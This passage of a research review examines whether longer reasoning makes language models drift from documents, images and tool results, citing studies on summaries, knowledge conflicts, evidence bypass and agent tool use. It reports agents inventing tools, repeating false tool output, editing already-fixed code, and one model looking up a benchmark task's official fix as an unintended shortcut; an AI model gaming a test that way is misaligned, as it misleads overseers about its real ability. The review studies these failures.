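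There is less evidence for the leading American models. On a version of MRCR with 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 59.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, attributes the older model's higher score to a very large thinking budget that the newer one doesn't support. That would fit the DeepSeek results, but the two Claude models also differ in other ways. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off thinking on that model. Researchers can still compare its effort settings, but at any setting the model may reason before even a direct lookup.

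## Does more reasoning make answers and summaries less faithful to a document?

A model may easily find the relevant part of a document but not keep to it. Researchers who study summaries call keeping to the source faithfulness, and the evidence that reasoning harms it is mixed. GPT-5's summaries scored lower for faithfulness at higher reasoning settings, but a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear trend. Thinking made two Claude models better at reporting facts stated in a text, but in one of three simulated worlds it also made them worse at predicting what would follow from those facts. Tests with deliberately false passages mostly compare different models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning length.

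### Summaries

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-5 summarize how-to articles, scientific papers and tables at reasoning settings from minimal to high. They scored the summaries with automatic metrics. ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a summary with one written by a person, barely changed as the reasoning setting rose. AlignScore and SummaC, which compare a summary with the source document, both fell, AlignScore more steeply. More reasoning seemed to make the summaries less accurate without improving them in other ways.

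Both source-based scores come from models trained to judge whether one text supports another. SummaC estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the source implies what the summary states. AlignScore rates how well the information in the two texts agrees. A difference in style can lower either score even when the summary has no errors. If a summary sentence correctly combines facts from two distant paragraphs, SummaC may give it a low score because no single sentence in the source implies it. A summary copied word for word from the source should score well even if it leaves out the main point. In Yuan and Zhang's data, the kinds of system that reworded their sources most had low SummaC scores. If GPT-5 rewords more when it reasons more, its scores could fall without any increase in errors.

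The scores could also miss real errors. One how-to article recommends cutting vegetables into pieces two to three inches long for cooking, but allows longer pieces for eating raw. When GPT-4.1 summarized the article in chunks and then combined the results, it dropped the condition and recommended two to three inches for all pieces. Nearly every word of that advice appears in the source.

Yuan and Zhang repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three thinking budgets.

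| Thinking budget (tokens) | News: AlignScore | News: SummaC | Papers: AlignScore | Papers: SummaC | Tables: AlignScore | Tables: SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.322 | 0.878 | 0.483 | 0.989 | 0.307 |
| 256 | 0.616 | 0.328 | 0.976 | 0.476 | 0.994 | 0.294 |
| 1,024 | 0.528 | 0.318 | 0.747 | 0.532 | 0.987 | 0.296 |

For scientific papers, the largest budget produced the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC score, so at least one score is misleading about whether the summaries improved. For news, both scores were highest at the middle budget. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 documents, and 1,024 tokens is a small budget for a reasoning model. The GPT-5 result is more consistent, but it depends on the same two scores.

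Human raters would be a better check, but they compared only five systems, not the different reasoning settings. They rated GPT-5 highest for faithfulness, at 4.42, while the other systems scored as low as 3.98. A language model acting as judge gave all five between 4.96 and 4.99, so its ratings barely distinguish them. GPT-5 at its medium setting also had the best average AlignScore and SummaC. These results are compatible with the decline at higher settings, since a reasoning model can be more faithful to its sources than other models and still become less faithful when it reasons for longer.

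### Stated facts and their consequences

A simulated world avoids the scoring problem because a program can work out the right answers. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gave models written descriptions of three kinds of world: rooms laid out on a grid, chess positions, and logs of commands typed into a computer. Some questions about the grid ask for a fact from the current description, such as how many blue balls are visible. Others ask about consequences, such as which squares a rising flood will have covered after several steps.

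The table shows the share of wrong answers about the grid world with thinking off and on.

| Type of question | Claude Opus 4.6, off → on | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the current description | 3.7% → 1.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% |
| Facts from earlier descriptions | 3.8% → 3.8% | 5.0% → 6.2% |
| Consequences | 20.1% → 25.2% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Whether the evidence settles the answer | 3.4% → 3.4% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
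| Several skills combined | 4.6% → 4.7% | 7.6% → 7.5% |

Thinking cut errors about stated facts by more than half, the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning caused drift from the document. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can answer those questions by reading carefully, but to make a prediction it must imagine a series of later states, and more reasoning gives it more chances to invent one. A wrong prediction may also be an ordinary reasoning error rather than drift.

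The increase in errors about consequences came mostly from turning thinking on. Sonnet's error rate rose from 19.7% with no thinking to 25.0% at the low setting and 27.1% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5's stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting. Sonnet's improvement on stated facts nearly vanished at the maximum setting, where it got 2.5% wrong, compared with 1.0% at the high setting. That might be a sign that very long reasoning does harm, but the difference is small.

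Thinking seems to have done the most harm on the easier predictions. The grid world has nine levels about consequences, and Liu and colleagues give separate figures for the six hardest. Thinking slightly lowered the simple average error rate across those six, from about 31% to 29% for Opus and from 30% to 28% for Sonnet. The overall rise in errors must therefore come mainly from the other three levels, which involve a fire, a flood and a choice of paths. Perhaps the models could already answer many of these questions correctly without thinking, and thinking led them to replace right answers with wrong ones.

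In the other two worlds, thinking reduced both kinds of error. On chess positions, Sonnet's error rate fell from 33.3% to 10.7% for what the board shows and from 49.0% to 44.0% for the consequences of a move. GPT-5.5's rates fell much further, from 47.3% to zero and from 43.0% to 1.0%. On the computer logs, Sonnet's error rate for consequences fell from 10.4% without thinking to 4.7% at the maximum setting. The grid world may differ because models have to pick up its unusual rules from the text, whereas they learn the rules of chess and of computer commands in training. If so, priors would be helping the models predict consequences correctly in chess and the logs.

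Reasoning had no clear effect on whether models recognized that a log didn't contain enough information to answer a question. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these questions right without reasoning, between 76.9% and 78.6% at three of its reasoning settings, and 84.3% at the fourth. There were just over 100 of these questions, so the drops amount to only two to four answers.

### Errors that stay in the reasoning

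As with images, a correct answer can follow reasoning that misreads the document. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models news articles with questions about them. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the article supported each answer and each sentence of the reasoning. The last two columns show how often the article supported every sentence of the reasoning.

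| Model | Answer supported | All reasoning supported | All key steps supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that these models stray from the article more in their reasoning than in their answers. But the figures for reasoning use a much stricter standard, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole chain count as a failure, and some of those sentences are just transitions or asides. The fairest comparison uses only the key steps, the sentences most relevant to the answer, but even then a chain may contain several. Suppose each chain had five, with independent errors. Then the first model's 39.1% would mean that the article supported about 83% of its key steps, which is better than the 67.4% for its answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figure would be 88%, slightly below the 92.0%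 for its answers. The results show that reasoning often contains at least one unsupported statement, but not that a typical sentence of reasoning is less reliable than the answer.

Some of these statements reflect real misreadings. Nie and colleagues took cases where the model had answered correctly despite an unsupported step and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misread point. The models gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of these questions. The rates are inflated because, out of five questions written for each case, the researchers kept the one with the most errors. Even so, a misreading that didn't affect the original answer could still lead to an unsupported answer to another question.

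Model size also affects how often answers are supported. On the same articles, the 7-billion-parameter version of the first model gave supported answers 87.2% of the time, so the results for very small models may not apply to large ones.

### Passages that contradict what a model has learned

In most of these tests, the document and the model's prior knowledge support the same answer. To separate their effects, researchers create a knowledge conflict by giving the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

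How researchers alter the passage has a large effect on the result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies that seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with one name replaced may still contain details that fit only the original person, which gives the model a reason to doubt it.

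In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tailored the conflict between belief and document to each model. They first asked a question in several ways and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then took a real passage that supported a different answer and had GPT-4o write an implausible passage supporting another. If a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. This method ensures that the passages contradict what the model believes. Without that check, a study may measure the model's ignorance of a fact instead of its response to a conflict.

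*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 followed the passages it was given about as often as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write long reasoning. On 100 questions, both models gave the false answer 78% of the time when the passage was false. With true passages, R1 gave the right answer 70% of the time and V3 69%. The rates may be higher with false passages because those passages, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for the test, stated their answers more plainly. The scoring also counted any response that contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it.

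In one case, the passage placed the Arctic Circle at Oslo. R1's reasoning included the correct latitudes, about 60 degrees north for Oslo and about 66.5 for the Arctic Circle, and roughly where in Norway the circle really runs. Despite this prior knowledge, R1 wrote "I have to go with what's written there" and answered Oslo.

A second experiment shows how a conflict can lengthen the reasoning. R1 saw 32 film-review snippets labeled positive or negative and had to label a new one. When all the labels were correct, it wrote 407 tokens on average and gave the usual label 98% of the time. When three-quarters were wrong, it wrote 2,412 tokens and gave the usual label 30% of the time. In one chain, it decided that the label depended on whether the number of e's was odd or even. The mixed labels caused both the longer reasoning and the drop in usual labels, but plotting these results against length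 would make it look as though longer reasoning pulls a model away from its prior and toward the evidence. When all the labels were wrong, R1 wrote only 1,184 tokens and gave the usual label 6% of the time.

None of these experiments varied how much a single model reasoned about the same conflict. The closest is *HalluWorld*, where some levels include a false notice that contradicts what the model has observed. In one such level, thinking raised the error rate from 35.0% to 37.5% for Opus and from 45.0% to 50.0% for Sonnet. In another, it lowered the rate from 46.7% to 39.6% for Opus and from 56.1% to 38.5% for Sonnet. The model has to choose between two parts of the text, so these results are only indirect evidence about how much it relies on prior knowledge.

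A chain of thought might state the model's usual answer before considering the evidence. Jeripity Venkata tested a related situation, in which the model's own answer appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation. When a question came with one false sentence, such as the wrong director for a film, and no earlier answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. With the earlier answer present, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models resisted most on well-known facts. The prompt with the earlier answer also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious. Reasoning that begins by recalling the usual answer could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this directly.

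### Higher accuracy, weaker response to evidence

Training can make a model more accurate on ordinary documents but less responsive to what they contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, using questions about scientific papers. They changed one fact in each paper, updated every mention that depended on it, and left the question and the remaining text unchanged. Reviewers checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer.

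They call it evidence bypass when a model that answered correctly from the original paper gives the same answer to the edited one. If $D$ is the original paper, $D'$ the edited one, $a$ the original answer and $\hat{a}(\cdot)$ the model's answer, the bypass rate is

$$P\left(\hat{a}(D') = a \mid \hat{a}(D) = a\right).$$

The model writes a new response to each version, so this test measures the paper's whole influence, including any that comes through the reasoning. The evidence-swap test can miss that part because it uses fixed text.

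Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. One was on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities a larger model assigns to each next token.

| Training | Accuracy on original papers | Accuracy on edited papers | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
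| A larger model's reasoning, if its answer was correct | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model would answer 490 correctly from the original papers and repeat about 98 of those answers after the papers were edited. After on-policy distillation, it would answer 524 correctly and repeat about 188. A test using only the original papers would show the improvement in accuracy but not the increase in answers that stayed the same when the evidence changed.

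There is also good evidence that the model relied on its priors instead of the paper. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the model favored each original answer before training, without the paper. Distillation raised the bypass rate by about 5 points where that preference was weakest and about 20 points where it was strongest. After training, the model was also less likely to recognize that it couldn't answer when they deleted the key evidence from a paper; the rate fell from 22.0% to 14.4%.

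Ordinary training examples allow this because the paper and the model's prior usually agree, so the model can get the right answer from either. The last row of the table shows a partial fix, which pairs each training question with two papers that support different answers, so a model that ignores the paper gets at least one wrong.

Training a model to copy a larger model's reasoning raised its bypass rate more than training it on answers alone did. That could help explain why some reasoning models depend less on their evidence than the models they came from. But the experiment didn't vary reasoning length, so a model trained this way might have the same bypass rate in short answers as in long ones.

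### When should a prior win?

Following the document is sometimes a mistake. A traveler who asks where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway needs the correct location, even if the document wrongly gives it as Oslo. Whether a model should rely on the document or on outside knowledge often depends on the task. A lawyer asking what a contract requires needs the contract's terms, even if they are unusual, while a model checking an article for errors needs to use outside knowledge.

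Current models imperfectly follow instructions about whether to rely on a document or their own knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, five models followed a false sentence in the document nearly every time when told to rely only on the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. In Sun and colleagues' tests, when GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, and an implausible one cut it to 71.8%. When it was supposed to answer from the passage, it did about 31 points worse if the passage was implausible than if it matched what the model already believed.

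If the task doesn't settle the matter, the right choice depends on how likely each source is to be wrong. Suppose a document gets facts like this one wrong 1% of the time. If a model's prior is right 99.9% of the time, as it might be for the latitude of a capital city, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favor of the prior, even assuming that every mistaken document makes this particular mistake:

$$\frac{0.999}{0.001} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 10.$$

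If the prior is right only 90% of the time, as it might be about who runs a company, the same calculation favors the document by about 11 to 1. A model should therefore defer to documents most readily on facts that change. In the Oslo case, R1 had enough information to report the passage's claim and explain why it was probably wrong, which would have helped almost any user more than the one-word answer.

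Reasoning models also seem better at ignoring documents that don't help. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, with five retrieved documents for each. The table covers cases where the search missed documents needed for the answer, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge or decline to answer. The last column includes only questions with a valid premise that the model had answered correctly without any documents.

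| Model | Type | Wrong answers | Correct when it already knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 18.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Reasoning | 15.4% | 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning | 25.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 25.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 31.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Non-reasoning | 35.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Non-reasoning | 36.6% | 77.8% |
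| Llama-3.3-70B | Non-reasoning | 18.3% | 68.2% |

All four reasoning models kept a correct answer more often than any of the other models. They also gave fewer wrong answers than the others, except for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave about as few as the best reasoning model by declining to answer 52% of the time. The models differ in age, size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The documents were also mostly unhelpful rather than false, so this test was easier than one that used fluent false passages.

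A test that counts every departure from the document as an error would penalize this kind of resistance. If longer reasoning helped a model notice and reject false passages, the test would count this as drift. A language model used as a judge can make the opposite mistake, marking an answer wrong because it conflicts with the judge's own prior beliefs, even though it follows the document. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for a toothache. The model under test was supposed to answer from the passage, and it repeated the advice, in agreement with the answer key. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

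## Do agents that reason longer disregard what their tools return?

Reasoning sometimes leads an agent to skip a tool it needs or overlook what a tool returned. But in the few experiments that made the same agent reason more, it generally looked things up and checked its work more, and its success mostly rose or stayed about the same. Agents also make the opposite mistake of trusting a tool that is wrong, but reasoning seems to make this less common. Agents often judge a result correctly and then don't act on that judgment, which may be harder to fix.

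An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In the usual design, known as ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and then a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's context. The model then reasons again, and the loop repeats until the model answers or runs out of steps.

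Tool results are evidence, like the images and documents discussed so far, but the agent's reasoning determines which results it gets. Reasoning can therefore weaken grounding before any evidence arrives, if the agent searches for the wrong thing or doesn't search at all.

### Reasoning instead of looking

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which an agent with thinking on used its tools badly or not at all. The agent was a Qwen3-8B model that planned the work and passed tasks to helpers, which could search the web, run code or read files. In the first case, the planner did a calculation without running code and got it wrong, while the planner with thinking off ran code. In the second, the planner made a strong guess about part of the question and wrote a search query to confirm it, although a neutral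 query had found the answer in one call. In the third, the planner decided it couldn't access a particular version of an online document and gave up without searching.

These are selected examples, and thinking helped overall. It raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools, and cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. The drop in calls isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, since on competition math problems accuracy rose from 20% to 55% while calls fell to zero. Thinking also prevented some pointless calls. Without it, the planner called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row.

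Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of neglect in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate nearly 4,000 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10. A high score meant that the agent kept planning without acting, issued several dependent commands without waiting for results, or quit based on its own predictions. Claude wasn't told whether each fix had worked. Among reasoning models, the share of bugs fixed was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point in a model's average score. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's text describes it as nearly three.

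The overthinking score measures how an agent works, not how long it reasons, and an agent whose run is already going badly may start to plan and guess more. In the one comparison that varied reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 and fixed 21.0% of the bugs at low effort, and scored 2.43 and fixed 29.1% at high effort. The difference in scores is small, but it suggests that more reasoning reduced overthinking in this sense. The format of the tool calls mattered more. With its built-in format, o1's score at high effort fell to 1.05 and it fixed 47.7% of the bugs.

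In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied agents that invent evidence. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. The agent had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, so it should have said it couldn't help. The table shows how often the agent invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

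| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, thinking before each call | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

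Yin and colleagues attribute the jump after training mainly to the reasoning step, because the two training runs were otherwise the same. But the model that thought first also learned the task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model that called tools directly. A model that has learned more thoroughly to call tools may also call them more readily when none fits. This can't fully explain the jump, since training on math word problems without any tools also raised the rates.

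Turning thinking on and off in the same model is a cleaner comparison, and the effect was mostly small. With no tools available, thinking added about 4 failures in 296 requests for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The only large increase was for Qwen3-8B when it was given an irrelevant tool. None of these comparisons varied the length of the reasoning.

### What agents do with more effort

Several studies from 2026 ran the same agent on the same tasks at different effort settings. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi-K3, an open model whose full reasoning is visible, and sorted its reasoning by purpose. With more effort, the share spent deriving conclusions from information the agent already had fell or barely changed on all five sets of tasks. That share should have grown if longer reasoning drew the agent away from its tools. Depending on the tasks,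 the largest increase was in looking things up, interpreting results or checking work. Average success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, with no measurable further gain at maximum effort.

A higher effort setting can also make an agent take more steps, so it doesn't necessarily lengthen the reasoning between an observation and the next action. The customer-service tasks best test the effect of longer reasoning between steps, because the number of turns stayed nearly constant while the reasoning grew. On those tasks, the share of reasoning about looking things up increased the most.

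Zeng and colleagues also shortened the reasoning itself. As Kimi-K3 worked, another model deleted repetitive or padded passages, and Kimi-K3 then chose its action from what remained. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and success went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, a set of general tool-use tasks, it removed 46%, and success went from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas. If the amount of text alone made the model rely less on its observations, removing nearly half of the reasoning should have helped. However, some of the deleted passages restated the evidence, and losing those reminders could have canceled out a benefit.

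Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that all eight models they tested on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, did more checking at higher effort. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Although this shortcut was unintended, the agent was seeking outside evidence instead of relying on its own reasoning.

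More checking didn't guarantee success. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement but failed the test for it, while the low-effort run passed. On another benchmark, the model at extra high effort failed eight tasks it had passed at high effort and passed five it had failed. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once at each setting, and in a follow-up with repeated runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

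More effort also helped when the tools changed during the work. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate with changing tools rose from 10% to 90% with higher effort, though each setting had only 20 episodes.

Some agent builders have a different impression. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), models that reason for too long start to assume things about their environment and skip checks, so the builders told Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls. That advice could still be right for particular models or for unusually long reasoning, but the effort experiments don't show that longer reasoning generally has this effect.

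### Observations that don't change the agent's belief

Agents can also overlook evidence they have already received. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a knife in a text-based simulated house. The agent sees a knife on the table, writes that it still needs to find one, and goes to search for it.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored an observation like this. At several points in each case, they asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the fact it had missed. They measured its belief as

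$$\beta = \left[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h, q)\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset, q)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the score the model gives to "yes" or "no" as its next word, $q$ is the question and $h$ is the history so far. The second bracket uses an empty history and removes any general leaning toward one answer.

The agent's belief was close to neutral before it acted. Just after the action, before the result came back, the belief was strongly wrong, and the result then corrected it only slightly. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the situation to the context, the belief became correct and the agents succeeded much more often, so the agents could use the fact when it was stated plainly.

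The wrong belief here formed during the task, apparently from what the agent expected its own action to do, so it isn't quite a prior. The experiment also didn't vary reasoning length. The proposed remedy makes the agent write more, by having it state what it expected, whether the observation matches, and what it now believes. This raised one trained 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%.

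Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, likewise found that reasoning after an observation helps an agent respond to it. Their agents had to move files without touching locked ones. Occasionally a message reported that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length didn't have the same effect, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

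Old reasoning can keep an agent acting on an outdated conclusion. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message announced a change that locked it. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times if its old notes were still in the context and 10 times if they had been deleted. When it had the old notes but reasoned again before acting, it moved the file 21 times.

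Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the agents' reasoning with text written for a history in which one lock was different. The agents acted on that text even though it contradicted the history they had been given. So observations seem to guide an agent's actions mainly through what it writes about them. This works well when the agent reads them correctly, but a mistake in its reasoning can override the evidence, much as the false sentences that Lyu and colleagues planted overrode images. The experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, so it can't show what happens as reasoning gets longer.

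### Trusting a tool that is wrong

An agent that always followed its tools would never disregard them, but it would repeat all their errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the relevant part of each tool's output, for example by making search results name a former German chancellor as the current one. On average, agents repeated the plausible false content in 68.0% of cases with search, 40.1% with summaries and 35.5% with code.

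Some of this trust is reasonable, since a fact may have changed after the agent's training. The errors are harder to excuse when the agent could answer correctly without the tool, yet in those cases it still adopted the false content 56.4% of the time with search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code.

The study compares versions of two Qwen models with and without thinking, but it doesn't vary how long they think.

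| Model and measure | Search, without → with thinking | Summaries, without → with thinking | Code, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, all questions | 81.9% → 63.1% | 42.2% → 32.5% | 52.2% → 39.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, all questions | 75.7% → 57.7% | 38.6% → 35.5% | 37.9% → 19.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, when right without the tool | 75.2% → 38.5% | 21.5% → 24.0% | 52.2% → 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, when right without the tool | 66.4% → 44.1% | 21.4% → 22.7% | 34.0% → 17.0% |

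Thinking lowered adoption of false content in nearly every comparison, most of all for search.

However, resisting false results can make models less accurate when the results are correct. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew. This cut adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

Faulty tool output can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-30B, which could call tools to read text in an image or detect objects. They asked for its answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The answer changed from wrong to right 11.8% of the time and from right to wrong 9.9% of the time. A smaller sample included 309 cases where the model had been right and the tool's output was wrong, and the model switched to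 a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). That figure is rough because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on 35% of the sample about whether the output was checkable or correct.

A tool report that flatly contradicted the picture had a much larger effect. When the tool reported detecting an object that was plainly in the picture, the model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible. When the tool reported that the object was absent, the probability fell to 14%, and an instruction to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised it only to 46%. The tool's report outweighed the image here, and the model's priors played little part. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the model's reasoning.

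### Judging a result without acting on it

When the Qwen thinking models in Yang and colleagues' study repeated a false result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user.

Programming agents show a similar gap. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents bug reports about code that had already been fixed. The agents changed the working code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, sometimes after finding that the bug was gone. More reasoning made little difference. Across four reasoning-effort settings, the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone rose only from 61.5% to 65.8%, a statistically insignificant change. Telling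 it to reproduce the bug first, and that it could stop if there was nothing to fix, raised the share from 60.5% to 88.5%, but also made it more likely to leave code alone that did need fixing.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents recognized useless search results and whether they stopped searching. They gave seven agents questions that required combining two facts, along with a search tool that could break down and return irrelevant paragraphs. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until they ran out of steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered one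 of them on its own. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent might also stop because time is running out, so Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

If useless results lead an agent to stop, $\Delta$ should be positive. For the four open models it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02.

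The original instructions didn't mention the limit on steps or say that leaving a question unanswered counted as wrong, so continuing to search was partly defensible. But when the instructions stated both, the smaller models mostly waited until the last step to answer, and doubling the limit made them wait longer. Showing them a running count of useless results didn't help. A reasoning mode led to some earlier stops, but these didn't depend on the evidence. Software that removed every option except answering, once the agent had judged five results useless, did work and raised $\Delta$ to between 0.33 and 0.37.

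These agents read the evidence correctly and didn't replace it with their priors. They would have done better to rely on their priors once the search tool had failed.

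## When does more reasoning lower accuracy, and is lost evidence the reason?

More reasoning lowers accuracy mainly on tasks that researchers built to produce this effect, which they call inverse scaling. In the best-known cases, the model keeps using its prompt but gives too much weight to irrelevant parts of it. Other declines seem to come from disorganized searching, more guessing, or repetitive text. Lost evidence probably explains few of these declines, though it may contribute to those on image questions.

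### Counting two things

Gema and colleagues wrote 5,000 questions that all have the answer 2. A typical one begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. One to five distractors in between look relevant but don't affect the answer. The distractors are numerical statements, such as probabilities, in half the questions and snippets of Python code in the other half.

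With little or no reasoning, the models got nearly all the numerical questions right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%. This happened both when the researchers requested more reasoning and when they ranked the model's attempts by length. With code snippets, accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers requested large reasoning budgets.

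DeepSeek R1 had the steepest drop. With five numerical distractors, it was right about 70% of the time in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest. But asking it to reason longer had no clear effect on its accuracy, so some attempts may have run longer because the distractors had already confused the model. The Opus 4 result is better evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy, since the drop also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

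OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100% accuracy on the numerical questions at every requested length. It also wrote much less than the other two models, which gave it fewer chances to go wrong. On the code questions, o3 improved with more reasoning and Opus 4 declined, but Opus 4 still scored higher, so the direction of a trend is a poor guide to which model is more accurate.

In one of Opus 4's failures, the prompt says that you have a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them to you. A friend thinks you are unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably even. Without reasoning, the model answered that you have 2 games. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, writing that their precision "suggests there might be a deeper mathematical relationship".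 It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which is even and below 38.

The model restated the sentence that settled the answer several times, so it had not lost that evidence. But it based its answer on other numbers in the prompt instead. Gema and colleagues observed that the models tried to use every piece of information they had. This often works, because most textbook problems contain only relevant numbers.

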